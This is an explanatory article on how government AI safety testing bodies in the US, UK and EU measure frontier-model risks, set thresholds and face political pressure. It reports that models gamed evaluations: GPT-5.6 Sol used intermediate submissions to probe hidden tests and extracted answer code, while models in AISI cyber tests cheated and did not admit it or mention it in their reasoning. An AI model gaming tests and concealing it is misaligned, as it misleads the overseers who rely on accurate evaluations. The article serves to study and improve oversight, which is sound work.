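# Who checks the government teams that judge whether an AI is safe?

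## Which government teams judge AI safety, and what do they decide?

Several governments employ specialists to test advanced AI systems and report on the dangers they find. Britain and the United States announced their teams in November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office early in 2024. These teams concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They look for harms that could spread well beyond a single user, including attacks on computer networks and help in making biological or chemical weapons. Defence and intelligence agencies have since begun their own testing to learn what an adversary could do with such systems and whether their own staff can rely on them.

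A few officials have a large say in a judgement that hardly anyone else can repeat. They often see a model before the public does, and some American testing is classified. How anyone might check them depends on what they do. Judging whether an AI is safe involves three jobs that different people can hold: measuring what a system can do, setting the level that counts as dangerous, and deciding what to do about the result.

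### Measurement, threshold and decision

To assess a model's safety, testers first obtain it from its developer, or download it if it is freely available. They then give it tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about. In a cyber test, they might place the model in a simulated company network and count how often it reaches files it should not be able to reach. They also use elicitation, which means giving the model the tools, prompts, time and computing power that bring out the most it can do, since a determined attacker would do the same. The assessment produces a measurement of what the model did under certain conditions.

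A result such as "three successes in ten attempts" is not enough to determine whether a system is dangerous. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the government will treat a system as dangerous. That choice requires technical knowledge, because it depends on how much damage an attacker could do with a tool that works three times in ten. It also requires a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and testers have no special authority on that question.

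In the last step, the clearance decision, someone releases, deploys, restricts or withholds the system. A government could measure well, choose a sensible threshold, and still clear a system that exceeds it, perhaps because a rival already sells something similar or a military commander wants the system now.

Nothing in Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, stops the release of an AI model that crosses the US government's threshold for cyber capabilities. Agencies measure those capabilities through a classified benchmarking process, and a model that crosses the threshold, which is also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary review, with no licence or compulsory clearance, that gives the government a 30-day window to examine a new model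 before its developer shares it with other trusted partners.

### The five bodies

The best-known American team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 the team became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of an executive order issued in late September. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*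 explains that the order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The latest change seems to affect only vocabulary, since the duties listed on NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Those duties include leading unclassified tests of commercial models for what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessing Chinese and other foreign systems. CAISI sees unreleased American models only with their developers' consent. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* lists five partners: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's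 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, leads classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, working with the Pentagon, the National Cyber Director and two other offices. The order concerns cyber capabilities, so the NSA's subject is narrower than CAISI's, but its role in the process is larger because the group of agencies that develops the benchmarks also has to determine which models count as covered. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order left that category undefined.

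Congress created the Pentagon's cross-functional team for AI models in the defence act for 2026 to write a common method for assessing the models that the armed forces use or are considering. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer heads the team. Under the statute (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025), the team has until June 2027 to finish the method, and the Defense Secretary has until January 2028 to apply it to every major AI system in the department. For this team, "safe" means fit for use by the government's own people, and developers deal with the team as suppliers.

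Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models for many of the same dangers as CAISI, and often tests the same models. The two have agreed to share research and testing.

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of the five backed by a regulator's powers. It is part of the European Commission and supervises developers who offer general-purpose models in the Union. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand information from those developers, run its own evaluations, issue fines, and order developers to restrict or withdraw a model. The enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, according to the Act's timetable.

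| Body | Whom it answers to | Must companies cooperate? | Can it block a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary; since autumn 2026, reportedly, White House officials too | No | No, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports |
| NSA classified testing | The Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | No | No |
| Pentagon cross-functional team | The Defense Secretary | Only as suppliers, through their contracts | Not alone; it designs the process by which the department approves uses |
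| AISI | Ministers in the science department | No | No |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission can, on the Office's work |

CAISI has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned after three months in the post. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST, so he currently holds both the director's job and the job that normally supervises it. In the Associated Press's November 2026 story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, two unnamed former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office as well.

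### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ, mostly because they count different things. Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. It set aside the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives an existing base of $11 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, counts $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that the government's technology modernisation fund is paying out over two years. In November the Associated Press still put the yearly allocation at $10 million.

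The administration has asked for more money for CAISI. NIST's fiscal 2027 budget submission would add $16 million, bringing CAISI to $27 million, though *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a staff briefing of 16 June, gave the total as $28 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

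AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at $15 million and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

Staff numbers are less clear. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. NIST's submission lists 93 posts in fiscal 2026 for all of NIST's AI work, including CAISI's, so CAISI's permanent staff is presumably smaller. The request for 2027 would add 34 posts, including five scientists to run evaluations and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work, on salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, conceded at the July hearing that such people could easily earn more in the private sector.

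A team's size affects its ability to check its work as well as to run tests. A team with only a few experts on biological weapons can seldom spare one to review a colleague's work from the beginning, and it may have to borrow or hire people from the companies to do the work at all.

### Who takes the decision

Four of the five bodies have no power of their own to keep a commercial model off the market. Unless another authority steps in, the developer decides whether to release the model, and may take the government's findings into account. AISI has had some success in influencing developers this way. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is evidence that AISI's testing is useful, and perhaps that it has a good working relationship with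 the developers, but developers choose what to include in these documents.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and customers temporarily lost access to them. Transformer found little sign that CAISI's tests affected the outcome, which it attributes to a contest among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and someone reportedly briefed Fall, then CAISI's director, on what the model could do. Transformer relied on two unnamed sources for its view of CAISI's role, so its account of who influenced whom deserves some caution.

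Even the reason for the controls is in doubt. The Congressional Research Service describes a suspension of access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests a response to measured danger. Financial Express, relaying the news agency UPI, ties the restrictions to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Both may be true. An auditor who read every test log CAISI kept that month would learn how well CAISI had tested, but not why the Commerce Department acted or later relented.

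This is the main difficulty with any plan to "check the assessors". Mistakes can happen at any of the three stages, and only the first reliably belongs to the assessment team. If the threshold is too generous, dangerous systems will pass even flawless testing. If a minister overrides a sound warning, the mistake happens in a conversation that no technical reviewer attends. Government purchasing works the same way. NIST's announcements include an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of models that federal agencies may buy, but the agencies then decide for themselves. The European arrangement brings testing and power closest together, but even there the AI Office prepares the case and the Commission holds the legal power to act on it.

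### Two kinds of wrong answer, and where they come from

An assessment can wrongly judge a dangerous system safe (a false clearance) or a safe system dangerous (a false alarm). With a given test, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 systems are dangerous, and that a test flags nine of those 10 and nine of the 90 safe ones. It produces one false clearance and nine false alarms, so half of its alarms are wrong. A lower threshold for flagging systems might catch the tenth dangerous system but raise the number of false alarms to 27. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the tenth system is, which no test result can settle.

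False alarms are also easier to notice than false clearances. A developer that suffers a false alarm knows at once, loses money and complains. People put at risk by a false clearance usually don't know until something goes wrong, and even then only if someone traces the harm to the model. An agency that uses complaints to guide its decisions will therefore hear far more about its false alarms than about its false clearances.

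As for why a team gets the answer wrong, four causes matter most, and they call for different remedies.

The first is an honest mistake. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious error the agent made along the way. Nobody here wants a wrong answer, and a second team with access to the full record would probably catch the error.

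A team, or the department above it, may gain from one answer rather than another. In its budget request, NIST justifies more money for CAISI partly as a way to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and a damaging report on an American model would do little for that aim. An agency can also gain from raising alarm, because finding grave dangers strengthens its case for a larger budget. Having a second team repeat the test does little good if that team has the same stake in the result.

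Even when the testers are unbiased, a superior who wants a particular conclusion can ask for softer wording, delay a report or replace the person in charge. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press fear that the White House arrangement could lead to findings "altered or muted" for the industry's benefit, but they did not point to a finding that anyone had changed.

The last cause is conformity, which can occur even when nobody gives orders or stands to gain. Members of a close team may drop their doubts because everyone else seems sure, and so agree without properly examining the alternatives. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink. Testers who trained in the same few laboratories and share the same methods might be prone to it, and shielding them from politicians would not help.

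### What "independent" can mean

Governments and companies often call their assessors independent, but the word can refer to at least five qualities, and a team may have only one of them.

Independence in appointment depends on who can hire and dismiss a team's head. CAISI has little of it. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Independence in budget depends on whether someone who dislikes a team's findings can cut its funding. CAISI relies on a yearly appropriation within a larger institute's budget. No statute yet sets out its duties, so an unfriendly administration could also shrink or close it without asking Congress to repeal a law.

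Access means that testers can see what they need without the developer's permission. Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel developers to give it. The private evaluation firms that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting are no better off. The Associated Press observes that the companies can limit what those firms see and can stop using them. Independence of method means that the team chooses its own tests and decides when it has run enough, without a client or a superior setting the questions in advance.

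A team with no power to decide anything can still be hard to ignore if it can publish without permission. NIST's budget submission measures CAISI's success by the number of reports it publishes, with a target of eight in 2027 if Congress grants the requested increase and four if it does not. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, although NIST's page lists an assessment of a Chinese model that came out in the middle of that month.

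These five protections address only some causes of error. Secure appointments and a secure budget make it harder to pressure the team from above. Full access and a free choice of method reduce honest mistakes. Publication helps against most causes of error because outsiders can look for flaws, but it is the hardest protection to grant when a report describes how to break into a power grid. None of the five by itself makes the members of a like-minded team challenge each other's views.

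Independence can also reduce a team's influence. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI's officials closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Transformer judges AISI more influential within its own government than CAISI is in Washington. But this closeness would also make it easier for a minister to pressure the testers, and outsiders would find it harder to tell if that had happened.

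## Where does judgement enter a safety test, and what must a checker see?

Outsiders can tell whether someone has improperly influenced an assessment only if they can see how the testers reached their conclusion. A test score depends on a series of choices: which danger to test for, which tasks to use, how hard to push the model, how to score what it did, how to calculate the uncertainty, where to put the threshold and how to word the conclusion. Reasonable testers can make each choice differently, so a checker needs a record of what the team chose and what it rejected.

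### Choosing the danger and the tasks

Someone first has to decide what to look for. When CAISI and the company Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem, the government picked the subject, according to Scale's policy chief Max Fenkell in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it concentrated on what the model could do rather than how it was inclined to behave. METR (2026) explained that it considers capability the more important limit, for now, on the risk of losing control of a model. Because METR published its reason, readers can disagree with it. Teams less often list the dangers they decided not to test. A checker should ask for that list, since re-running a team's tests won't reveal a danger the team never looked for.

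The team then picks its tasks. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI noted that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Many real networks are harder to attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

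Failures need the same care. Mythos Preview at first couldn't finish AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI reported that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model was bad at such attacks. To catch this mistake, a checker needs the tasks and a log of what the model did in each one.

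### Elicitation and the version tested

AISI's cyber work in 2026 used two limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected models to do better with more. In the shorter tasks from which it calculates trends, it allowed only 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the lower cap understates what models can do, but without the cap the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the trend. Both limits suit their purpose, but a minister who took the trend figure for the most an attacker could achieve would badly underestimate it.

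A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. As *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, nobody can tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would have helped the model solve more tasks. The record should list every setting the team tried, including those it discarded, and state whether the developer's safeguards were on.

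Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their prompts until a model does well on certain questions and then report its score on those same questions, they will probably overstate its ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test and not looking at them until the adjustments are finished.

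The record also has to identify the exact version of the model. Developers may keep improving a model after they hand over a copy, without changing its name. The first copy, or "checkpoint", of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official who had cleared "Claude Mythos Preview" based on the first result would have had out-of-date evidence, even though the model's name was the same. The same version can also perform differently depending on which company runs it and with what settings, so the Network wants testers to record both.

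### Scoring

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on scoring. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths and estimates a "50% time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

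METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is sensible, because the model didn't do the task, but it may understate the ability of a model that could also have succeeded honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate ability, because it treats skill at breaking the test as skill at the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the interval stretched to more than five years of full-time work.

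Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers could not have known how fragile that number was. An outsider checking the scoring would need the rule, the date the team adopted it and the transcripts, which are the full logs of what the model did. They would also need the exact instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

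Testers also have to notice when a model cheats. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it in some of AISI's cyber tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. To count attempts on a larger scale, it used an AI monitor, which it tested on examples of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor may miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

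CAISI built an AI tool to search the logs of its earlier tests and found models that had got hold of solutions or fooled the scoring system. Staff confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported, which they could do only because CAISI had kept the logs. A checker who read only a few transcripts might have missed these cases, since CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour.

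### When an AI does the grading

Testers increasingly use AI models to mark answers and to look for cheating. A simple program can check whether a model found a hidden password, but judging a plan for making a chemical takes expert knowledge, and few teams can afford to have experts read thousands of answers. The Network advises testers to compare an AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample and to consider using more than one grader.

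A grader made by the company whose model is under test may have learned from similar data and share that model's misconceptions, so it could accept a wrong answer that another grader would reject. It might also favour answers written in its own style. If the company runs the grader on its own servers, the company could see the questions and answers, and could change the grader between assessments. It is unclear how much these risks distort government tests, but a team can check for distortion cheaply by keeping the answers and asking a grader from another company, and a few human experts, to mark them again. If the marks change a lot, the team shouldn't rely on the original ones.

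The team should also record the grader's exact version and instructions. Agreement between graders is reassuring but doesn't prove them right, because models from different companies can miss the same things, and so can human reviewers.

### What a small number of runs can show

Suppose a team asks a model for help with something dangerous 100 times, and the model refuses every time. The team can say, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about 3% of the time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. A 3% failure rate would mean about 30,000 failures in a million such requests. The team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000.

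Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that test runs resemble real use, whereas attackers look for a request that works and then repeat it.

AISI's results for Mythos Preview also come from few runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is better, though it probably is, since it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Someone with the logs could learn more by comparing how many of the 32 steps each checkpoint completed in each run (the older one averaged 22) than by counting complete successes.

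More runs on the same network wouldn't show how a model would do on a different one. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes NIST guidance that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The guidance, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses statistical models to estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

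Testers can also show how far a result depends on particular data. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It then left out each model in turn and found that the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also disclosed two weaknesses that this check couldn't address. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and many of its task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times.

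### Setting the threshold and writing the conclusion

A team that sets its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict it wants. A checker should look for a dated document that names who set the threshold and describes what result would cross it. METR used a threshold set by the developer when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

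Since METR didn't trust its time-horizon figures, it based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR may well have been right, but re-scoring every one of its runs wouldn't show whether it was. To check a conclusion like this, a checker has to trace it back to each piece of evidence and find out who produced it.

The wording can also change before publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For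 a government team, the record of such changes would include the drafts, comments from superiors and the developer, and any objections from the testers.

### Four ways to check a result

**Re-running the tests** can reveal a lucky result, a software fault or a mix-up over versions. The second team needs the same checkpoint, but the developer may have replaced it, and in Britain and the United States the developer can refuse access. Even with the same checkpoint, the results may differ, because a model's answers can vary even when testers set its randomness to zero. If the second team copies the first team's tasks and prompts, it will also copy their faults. Replication would be more useful if the second team did its own elicitation.

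**Blind re-scoring** takes less work because it uses existing transcripts. New scorers judge the runs without knowing the model's name or the original score. Two groups reading METR's transcripts might have disagreed about whether a trick broke the rules, and their rate of disagreement would have shown how much the result depended on opinion. But scorers can't tell from the transcripts what the model would have done with better tools or more time.

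**Held-back questions** can expose a model that has learned the test. If it does much better on public questions than on secret ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones, perhaps by accident. DualChem's 600 questions are secret for this reason, although a company's part in writing a government test creates conflicts of interest. NIST also runs a voluntary programme, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that tests models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen. The programme's first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). A government could test for dangerous capabilities in much the same way.

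**A protocol published in advance** makes it harder for a team to change the rules after seeing the results. METR's standing rule on cheating gave it some protection against the charge that it invented the rule to give GPT-5.6 Sol a low score. A protocol can still be flawed, and testers sometimes have good reason to depart from it. METR did the calculation its rule required but then declined to rely on the result.

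### Reporting standards are still new

Early in 2026, NIST conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". In tests for "scheming", researchers look for signs that a model is secretly doing things its makers don't want. An AISI report quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

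The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, is an improvement because it calls for full logs from both the model and any AI grader, along with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code. Another team could use these to reconstruct most of a test. But the guide mainly covers automatically scored tests of capability. It leaves out studies of "uplift", meaning how much an AI adds to what a person could do without it, and NIST did not publish a draft on those until November (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, so it offers testers little help with the threshold and the written conclusion, where a superior can most easily intervene.

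Small teams have little time to keep good records. AISI worries that outside testers will face pressure to work so quickly that they can't verify their results properly. The Network doesn't say which of its recommendations a team should put first if it can't follow them all.

### How much to disclose

Full disclosure could do harm. A criminal might learn from the transcript of a successful attack on a simulated network how to attack a real one. A developer with the questions could train its model to pass the test. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. The Network also recommends keeping questions or answers private where contamination is a risk.

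These are good reasons to keep dangerous transcripts and live test questions from the public, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of runs, the token limit, the scoring rule or the margin of error. AISI published the number of attempts, the token limit and the main weaknesses of its Mythos Preview tests without giving anyone a usable attack. METR described two of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheats in one sentence. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could examine whatever is not published.

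A team can also commit itself to a protocol without revealing it. Before testing, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Outsiders can't recover the file from the code, but a reviewer who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has altered it. Once a test has become too easy to be useful, the team could release the test's harmless questions so that outsiders can look for errors.

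When a test is kept secret, fewer people can find its mistakes. A test also becomes less secret as it is used. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, every test sends the questions there, so the government team needs either an agreement that bars the developer from keeping them or a copy of the model to run itself. The public may see almost nothing of a classified test, and any check depends on whether someone outside the team has the clearance to see it.

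## Who can give the American assessors orders, or stop them publishing?

The assessors' superiors are usually best placed to see an assessment, classified or not. They can send back a weak report, ask for more tests or insist on a second opinion. They can also replace the team's head or hold back a report, and the team can do little about it.

Formally, CAISI's director answers to the president through the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary. But in 2026, several of the most important instructions reportedly came from White House officials outside that chain, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Outsiders could see some of the results, such as a missing web notice or a new acting director, but they usually couldn't tell who had ordered them or why.

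### CAISI's year

In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he became CAISI's director. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House demanded his resignation after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with the company. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Some officials thought the dispute was the reason for his removal, though past employment with a developer can also be a genuine conflict of interest.

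At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this in October from the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed senior Commerce official. If the official was right, the White House helped run CAISI for months before the public heard of it.

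Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, soon after Fall took over, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It put the model about eight months behind the leading American systems, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

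Also in May, a notice announcing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer found no public explanation. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had CAISI take the notice down while they finished an executive order on AI (the Hindustan Times also carries the story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The agreements seem to still be in place, since later lists of CAISI's partners include all three companies.

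Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. About a week later, the same Journal story reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could carry on testing and advising other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted reply, which praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

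The Journal's sources described the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. Some officials resented this because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. People on the losing side of such a dispute have a reason to describe it this way. A more innocent explanation is that agencies designing a secret test of cyber capabilities might reasonably want a civilian team to wait until they have agreed what it can publish.

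That explanation became less convincing over the summer. A White House official told Semafor that the voluntary review framework required by the order was ready by its 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

But CAISI still published some assessments during the halt. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That month, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AISI, also published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's results "are no longer being published",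 but then quoted the Kimi K3 study from July.

Both July reports concern Chinese models. The administration may have allowed CAISI to publish findings about foreign competitors while holding back findings about American companies, but none of the reporting describes such a rule. CAISI had also written about Chinese models before June, so the July reports may just be its usual work. If the rule does exist, Americans can't read what CAISI has found about the weaknesses of the models they are more likely to use.

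### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Straight Arrow News describes the restrictions as an order about foreign access, while NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* describes them as a temporary block on the models. Lutnick lifted them after nearly three weeks, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns.

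His explanation implies that someone had identified a danger and then established that Anthropic had reduced it. CAISI was an obvious candidate to do both. But Fall was not among the seven officials who, according to Transformer, citing Politico, weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. Those seven were Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, and three White House aides.

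Fall did become involved soon afterwards, holding technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Financial Express, citing Politico, reports that he was behind the discussions about restoring access. But Transformer credits Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

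Transformer gives CAISI a similarly marginal role in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved.

CAISI's technical advice may have shaped the terms on which Anthropic got its models back, but these accounts don't suggest that a test result decided the outcome. Without the test results from before and after the restrictions, an outsider can't tell whether the danger fell during those three weeks or the people who wanted to reopen access won the argument.

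### Fall's resignation and the new reporting line

Fall resigned in July. The administration gave no reason, and the timing alone is poor evidence that he left over Mythos or the publication halt. Straight Arrow News counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Earlier that month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

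On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. In November, the Associated Press described an informal reporting line, citing two unnamed former officials.

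The sources for the two stories had different interests. A White House official was defending the change, while the former officials wanted anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. Both stories described a move in the same direction, so an arrangement of this kind probably exists, but its form is unclear. The Information described three people changing offices, while the Associated Press described an informal reporting line. An informal line is harder to check because there may be no document showing who can overrule whom.

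### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI by name. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the classified benchmarking and the voluntary framework for reviewing models. It divides the responsibilities as follows:

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they consult |
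|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the benchmarking process, determine the threshold and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury Secretary; the Defense Secretary (the order's "Secretary of War"), through the NSA director; and the Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST |
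| Make the "determination" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon representatives |

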